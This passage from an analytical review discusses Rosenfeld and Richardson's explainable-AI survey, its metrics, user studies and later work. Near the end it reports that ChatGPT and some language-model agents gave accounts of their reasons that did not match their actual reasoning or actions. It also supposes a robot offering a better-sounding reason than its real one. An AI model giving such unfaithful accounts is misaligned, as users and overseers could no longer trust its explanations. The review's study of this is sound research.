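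Subtraction avoids the main fault of the 2019 formula, because λ can change which model scores higher. Suppose one model has nine rules and 96% accuracy, and another has three rules and 94% accuracy. When λ is 0.001, the longer model scores higher, at 0.952 to 0.938. When λ is 0.005, the shorter one does, at 0.93 to 0.92. But a fixed penalty per rule becomes implausible for large models. At 0.005 per rule, a tree with 99.5% accuracy scores zero when it has 200 rules and less than zero when it has more.

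**F** is the number of features in the explanation, with the same kind of penalty. Rosenfeld suggests that about seven features might carry no penalty, based on George Miller's estimate of how many items people can hold in mind, but asks for more research on this. A feature that combines several measurements counts as one if the intended user understands it equally well, so calculating F requires some knowledge of the user.

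**S** is stability. The researcher resamples the training data slightly, generates the explanation again and measures how similar the two versions are. One suggested measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items across both. Suppose the hospital's explanation lists age, blood pressure and weight, and after resampling it lists age, blood pressure and cholesterol. The sets share two of four features, so the similarity is 0.5. The penalty is λ × (1 − similarity), or 0.05 if λ is 0.1 for this metric.

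An explanation that attributes every prediction to age would be perfectly stable but might be useless. Rosenfeld describes a test by Adebayo and colleagues that can detect some of these explanations. The test shuffles all the labels in the training data, which leaves nothing real to learn. If the explanation stays the same, it did not depend on the data.

### The case against relying on user studies

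Rosenfeld recommends these metrics because user studies, the usual "gold standard", are hard to run and can mislead. Confirmation bias may lead researchers to design a study that favours the explanation they already believe in, and participants may like an explanation that doesn't match the model's logic. Following Rudin, Rosenfeld argues that if the explanation uses different logic from the black box, it is unclear what the study has evaluated, and if it uses the same logic, the designer could replace the black box with it.

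This is a good argument against using user satisfaction as evidence that a system is fair or safe. It is less convincing when the aim is better decisions, because an unfaithful explanation might still help radiologists catch the agent's mistakes, and a study that counts mistakes would show this.

Rosenfeld also cites a study of 3,800 people as evidence that better explanations don't necessarily improve group behaviour and that more detailed ones hurt performance. That study, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), tested individuals, not groups. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression that had either two features or eight. In each case, some could see the model's weights and others saw only a black box. Everybody got the same predictions for the same apartments, so only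 the presentation could explain a difference in behaviour.

For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw the actual prediction and then gave their own estimate. In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing their model's predictions. But they followed the predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box did. Following them more closely would have helped on typical apartments, where the model was more accurate than the participants.

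The researchers also invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced the apartment much too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, gave the same result.

The participants who understood the model best did not accept its advice more readily, and seeing its weights made people worse at catching a large mistake. A single grade for E, as in the 2019 formula, would not show either result.

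Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people overlooked the strange layout because the weights gave them too much to look at. Two more experiments fit this explanation. When participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, those who saw the weights were no worse at correcting the mistake. The disadvantage also disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual apartments.

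Rosenfeld is right that detail did harm in places. In the first two experiments, the people who saw all eight weights were the worst at guessing the model's predictions and gave the least accurate estimates of typical prices. This is some support for F. But these participants saw the model itself, not a separate explanation that might not be faithful to it, so the study has little bearing on Rosenfeld's complaint about post-hoc methods. The two-feature display would do very well on Rosenfeld's metrics, with a D of zero and only two features, but it didn't help people notice the bad price. The researchers learned this only by testing people, and they recommend more testing.

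Researchers can limit confirmation bias by publishing their hypotheses before collecting data, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did in this study. They predicted that people would follow the clear two-feature model more closely, and reported that they were wrong. Because somebody has to choose λ and c, confirmation bias could also affect D, R, F and S, although Rosenfeld claims it cannot. For example, a developer whose explanation has seven rules could set c to seven. Rosenfeld suggests user studies as one way to choose such values, so the metrics can depend on user studies too.

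### Metrics and user studies since 2021

Researchers have since produced many metrics of this kind. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, found 362 publications on metrics that need no human participants and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. They share Rosenfeld's concern about confirmation bias, especially when developers judge their own systems. They also point out that people can't reliably tell a bad explanation from a bad model. If a heat map highlights the sky in a photograph of a bird, the network may have used the sky, or the map may be wrong.

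Even so, Dembinsky and colleagues call evaluation with people the gold standard for judging whether an explanation helps anyone. They recommend using metrics to test faithfulness and people to test comprehensibility, since an explanation can be faithful without being plausible, and vice versa. Separate tests are more sensible than one overall score, because a high score on one can't hide a failure on the other.

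Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object that researchers running user studies often ask participants whether they understood or liked an explanation, which reveals only their opinions. In the first experiment of the apartment study, for example, participants reported more confidence in the clear two-feature model than in the eight-feature black box, but they didn't follow its predictions any more closely.

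Gyevnar and Towers propose measuring behaviour instead. They work on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, and illustrate their tests with a small game where a soldier protects villagers from skeletons. After seeing an explanation, a participant might be asked to predict the soldier's next move, identify its goal from a list, or say what change in the scene would make it act differently. When people and agents work as a team, researchers can measure how well they complete the task and how often they get in each other's way.

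Gyevnar and Towers list weaknesses in these tests. The next move may be easy to guess, and an explanation that includes it reveals the answer. A team may also do well without any explanation, so a fair test needs a comparison group that doesn't get one. For XYZ, the equivalent would be to count how many of the agent's mistakes radiologists catch with each explanation and with none.

Rosenfeld has continued to work on metrics. *An algorithm to optimize explainability using feature ensembles* (Lazebnik, Bunimovich-Mendrazitsky and Rosenfeld, 2024) presents a method for choosing a model's features that takes explainability into account through the size and stability of the feature set, which are close to F and S. On average, the method beats other feature-selection algorithms by over 8% on size and 7% on stability. These results show that a program can optimise the two measures, but not that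 anyone understands the resulting models better.

Stability is also harder to define than the 2021 proposal suggests. Lazebnik and Rosenfeld (2024), in *A new definition for feature selection stability analysis*, show that existing measures miss some common data problems and propose a new definition. These problems include values that are missing more often in some parts of the data than in others, and drift, when new data gradually stop resembling the old. If the hospital started to treat much younger patients, for example, its explanation might change completely, even though it had barely changed when the hospital resampled its old records.

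Xu, Anguita and colleagues reported in 2026 that post-hoc explanations for images often vary when the input, the model or the explanation method changes. A popular remedy is to combine several explanations into one. Xu and colleagues analyse when this works and when it fails, because most earlier evidence for it was purely empirical. A combined heat map may be more stable than any single one, but it will still contain any error that all the methods share.

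## The survey's place among XAI surveys and its later use

Rosenfeld and Richardson claim originality for treating why, who, what, when and how together. They name six earlier surveys and recommend reading them alongside their own, because each covers only part of the subject. Guidotti and colleagues, and Montavon and colleagues, wrote about interpreting black-box models, and another survey covers visualisation tools for deep neural networks. Abdul and colleagues approached explainable systems from human–computer interaction and used topic modelling, a statistical method, to find trends in that literature. Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote about evaluation. For transparent algorithms, Rosenfeld and Richardson cite a 2002 review by Dreiseitl and Ohno-Machado, which is an odd choice because it covers neural networks as well as logistic regression.

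Asking the questions together helps because the answer to one can rule out answers to another. A survey of black-box methods can help the hospital choose between LIME and a second tree for its heart-risk network, but it is of little use if the hospital can't use a black box for legal reasons, which Rosenfeld and Richardson think is possible. They add that prototypes may be enough for a regular user if performance matters most and the aim is to build trust.

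Rosenfeld and Richardson write that no other study touches on every aspect they cover, but Viganò and Magazzeni had come close. In their 2018 paper on explainable security, they ask six questions: who, what, where, when, why and how. Rosenfeld and Richardson list that paper under why, who and when. They added definitions and an application to machine-learning agents in general.

### What the table counts

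Rosenfeld and Richardson sort earlier papers by the question each one addresses. The numbers of entries are:

| Topic | Entries |
|---|---|
| Definitions | 8 |
| Why | 5 |
| Who | 4 |
| What: transparent models | 22 |
| What: model tools | 21 |
| What: visualisation | 17 |
| What: prototypes | 4 |
| What: feature analysis | 3 |
| What: outcome tools | 3 |
| When | 4 |
| How to evaluate | 5 |

Rosenfeld and Richardson argue that researchers have neglected everything except methods, and their evidence is that "What" has 70 entries while the other four questions have 18 combined. Counting papers instead of entries widens the gap to 68 against 14, because Doshi-Velez and Kim's paper and Viganò and Magazzeni's each account for three of the 18 entries.

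These numbers are weak evidence about the field. Rosenfeld and Richardson list papers they "encountered" and report no databases, search terms or rules for inclusion. They sorted the papers by what they felt was each one's focus. For example, they list the paper that introduced LIME under "why" and under model tools but not under outcome tools, although LIME is their main example of an outcome tool.

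The rows also count different kinds of work. Papers in the "why" row presumably discuss reasons for explaining something, while those in the "transparent models" row apparently only have to present or use such a model. The latter include a 1989 paper on an algorithm for learning rules and a urology paper, co-written by Rosenfeld, on the risk factors for operations that find no stone. Many more papers on decision trees or logistic regression would qualify, so the ratio of 70 to 18 depends heavily on how many of them the survey includes.

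### A systematic review from the same month

Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues (2019) published the review *Explainable Agents and Robots* in May 2019, the month Rosenfeld and Richardson's survey appeared online. The review followed a protocol for finding and selecting papers, which the survey lacks. Anjomshoae's team set nine research questions and searched IEEE Xplore, ScienceDirect, the ACM's library and Google Scholar with a published list of keywords. They found 303 papers and kept 62 after checking them against seven criteria. To qualify, a paper had to date from 2008 or later, make its own contribution instead of surveying other work, and describe an agent that explicitly communicates its explanations.

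Anjomshoae and colleagues reviewed *goal-driven* XAI, in which an agent or robot explains its own behaviour, for example by citing its goals. They excluded *data-driven* XAI, which explains how a machine-learning model gets from its input to its output. The two reviews therefore overlap less than their titles suggest. Anjomshoae and colleagues would have left out the heart-risk classifier, for instance, which is a typical case for Rosenfeld and Richardson.

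Even so, their results support part of Rosenfeld and Richardson's complaint. Many of the 62 papers were purely conceptual, had no evaluation or used fairly simple scenarios, and only a few dealt with adapting explanations to the user or the context. So "how" and "who" got little attention. "Why" got more, since most of the papers gave some reason for providing explanations. Transparency was a motive in 28 papers, trust in 22 and debugging in three. But Rosenfeld and Richardson probably had in mind papers that study the question, which is harder than stating a motive.

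A reader can repeat Anjomshoae and colleagues' search and dispute their exclusions, which isn't possible with the survey's table. But their protocol would have excluded both MYCIN and Achinstein's theory of explanation as too old, and the survey's discussion of definitions is better for including them.

### What later authors took from the survey

Rosenfeld and Richardson's article had 194 citations in Scopus by April 2026, or about 28 a year. Crossref counted 181 in May 2026. Their extended abstract had only six in Scopus by August.

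*AI for Explaining Decisions in Multi-Agent Environments* (Kraus, Azaria and colleagues, 2020) briefly cites the article as one of three works to show that researchers have studied XAI extensively. Kraus and Azaria had both written with Richardson before, so they probably knew the survey well, but they address a problem it doesn't cover, that of systems that have to balance several people's preferences. For example, a ride-sharing program suggests that Bob share a taxi with Alice, who will get out first. Bob may be happier with this if the program tells him that Alice teaches at 8 a.m. and would otherwise be late, but Alice might not want him to know. The survey's "who" covers the people who receive an explanation, but not people like Alice, whose information the explanation reveals.

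Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues (2022), in *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI*, also mention the survey only in passing, in a sentence about explainable agents. This is more surprising because their subject is terminology. They invited 18 experts to a public meeting in 2021 to work towards definitions that the technical and social sciences could share. The survey is not among the eight works they name as distinguishing "interpretable" from "explainable".

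The survey's definition of transparency would have helped with a disagreement that Graziani and colleagues describe. They write that in law, transparency depends on what the recipient can understand, while engineers treat it as an objective property of the system. If asked about a car's transparency, engineers would think of the pistons, while lawyers would think of whether the driver knows how to start and stop it. Rosenfeld and Richardson require both kinds of transparency, so a lawyer and an engineer could use the terms "explicitness" and "faithfulness" to say which kind is missing.

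In *Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues*, Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues (2019) summarise the survey's notation and five questions in an overview of similar reviews, but they don't adopt its definition of explainability. They define explainability as the ability of robots and virtual characters to provide information about their inner workings through social cues, such as gaze, so that an observer can infer how or why they behave as they do. The survey instead defines it as the user's ability to understand. Wallkötter and colleagues reviewed 32 of the 263 papers returned by a Scopus search and found that all the definitions in those 32 referred to a capability of the agent or a part of the system, so the survey's usage was unusual in robotics from the start.

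In *When to explain*, Krause and Vossen (2020) focused on the question of timing and tried to improve on the survey's answer. They object that Rosenfeld and Richardson consider timing only in relation to the task, and ignore communication and the user's current state. The criticism is fair, because the survey's options of "before, during or after the task" help a designer choose which stage to plan for, but don't help an agent decide whether a particular user needs an explanation now.

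Krause and Vossen propose a list of triggers. The direct ones are a question or command from the user, and urgency, as when an agent in a care home notices something that a person has overlooked. The indirect ones include signs of confusion, the agent's own uncertainty, and a conflict between its beliefs and the user's. A camera might detect lowered eyebrows and tightened eyelids, and a microphone might pick up rising intonation or an "um", which marks more uncertainty than an "uh". In the hospital, the program could offer more detail to a physician who hesitates over a prediction, even if she hasn't asked.

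They had not yet built such an agent, and a user's apparent confusion would be an unreliable trigger for it. The physician may frown because the patient is very ill, or may be confident and wrong. In the apartment-price experiments, people who could see a model's weights were worse at correcting a large mistake, but nothing suggests that they looked confused, so a trigger based on confusion would miss users like these.

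Verhagen and colleagues offer the clearest alternative to the survey's definitions and would rename its main concepts. In their example, a robot and a person search a burning house. If the robot says only that they should search the kitchen, it discloses its plan. Verhagen and colleagues call this transparency, and it makes the robot *interpretable*. If the robot adds that its sensors show two trapped people there, it also clarifies its reason. They call this explainability, and it makes the robot *understandable*. Under these definitions, a system can be transparent before its user understands its reasons, which Rosenfeld and Richardson's definition rules out.

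This scheme suits conversation between teammates better than the survey's notation does. But if the robot chose the kitchen because it was nearest, and mentioned the sensors only because they sounded like a better reason, none of Verhagen and colleagues' four main terms describes the problem. In the survey's terms, the explanation is explicit but not faithful.

Verhagen and colleagues class the survey as data-driven XAI, while Graziani and colleagues cite it as work on explainable agents. Both descriptions are understandable because the survey's title and journal are about agents, but its formal definitions describe an algorithm that predicts labels from a table of records. The definitions include no symbols for an agent's goals or plans, or for other agents.

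### Later frameworks that do not use it

Judging by one prominent overview, the survey's six ways of generating an interpretation have had less influence than its definitions. In *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, Speith (2022) examined eleven papers from 2019 to 2021, including the survey by Guidotti and colleagues, but did not cite Rosenfeld and Richardson. Speith did not select the papers systematically, so the omission is only weak evidence.

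Speith's analysis helps to explain why the six categories overlap. Some taxonomies sort methods by how they work and others by what they produce. A third type uses several independent properties, such as whether a method explains one prediction or the whole model. A fourth type, which includes Rosenfeld and Richardson's taxonomy, mixes these approaches. Its model tools and outcome tools differ in scope, for example, but visualisation is a form of output, so one method can fit several categories. Rosenfeld and Richardson acknowledge that LIME explains an outcome using both feature analysis and visualisation. A designer would find it easier to choose the scope and the form of output separately.

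Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, don't cite the survey either, but their scoresheet, which has no weights or total, is an alternative to the survey's utility formula. An assessor records whether explanations are reliable, meaning that they match the system's actual reasoning, and what steps the developers have taken to ensure this. Reliability in this sense is close to the survey's faithfulness. The assessor also records whether users can find out how the system works and how well it performs, whether explanations can suit individual users, and which questions the system can answer, such as "why?", "why not?" and "what if?" The scoresheet has no entry for timing, so it doesn't replace all five of the survey's questions.

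Winikoff and colleagues tried the scoresheet on six systems. One was ChatGPT, which they asked to plan trips to Wellington, New Zealand. It answered many types of question and did better than they expected, but they found no information on any measures to ensure that its answers reflected its real reasons. When asked why it hadn't recommended a particular café, it mostly listed reasons to go there. A search-and-rescue simulation could also answer a range of questions, and they rated its explanations as reliable because it built them from logs of what it had done. Only the scoresheet's developers had used it at that point, and other assessors might fill it in differently.

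No paper from 2025 or 2026 seems to apply the survey's five questions to agents built on language models. Recent work divides the subject in other ways. Like the survey, *Making Sense of the Unsensible* (2025) starts by asking why explainability is essential, but it judges explanations of language models by their faithfulness, truthfulness, plausibility and contrastivity. Contrastivity recalls van Fraassen's contrastive why-questions.

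Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TriEx*, study language-model agents in strategy games where players have incomplete information. They record the reasons an agent gives for each action and its changing beliefs about its opponents, and check both against reference signals from the game. They find systematic mismatches between what the agents said, believed and did. An agent's own account of its reasons doesn't fit neatly into any of the survey's six categories. Until someone has checked it in this way, it is closest to what Rosenfeld and Richardson call a justification.
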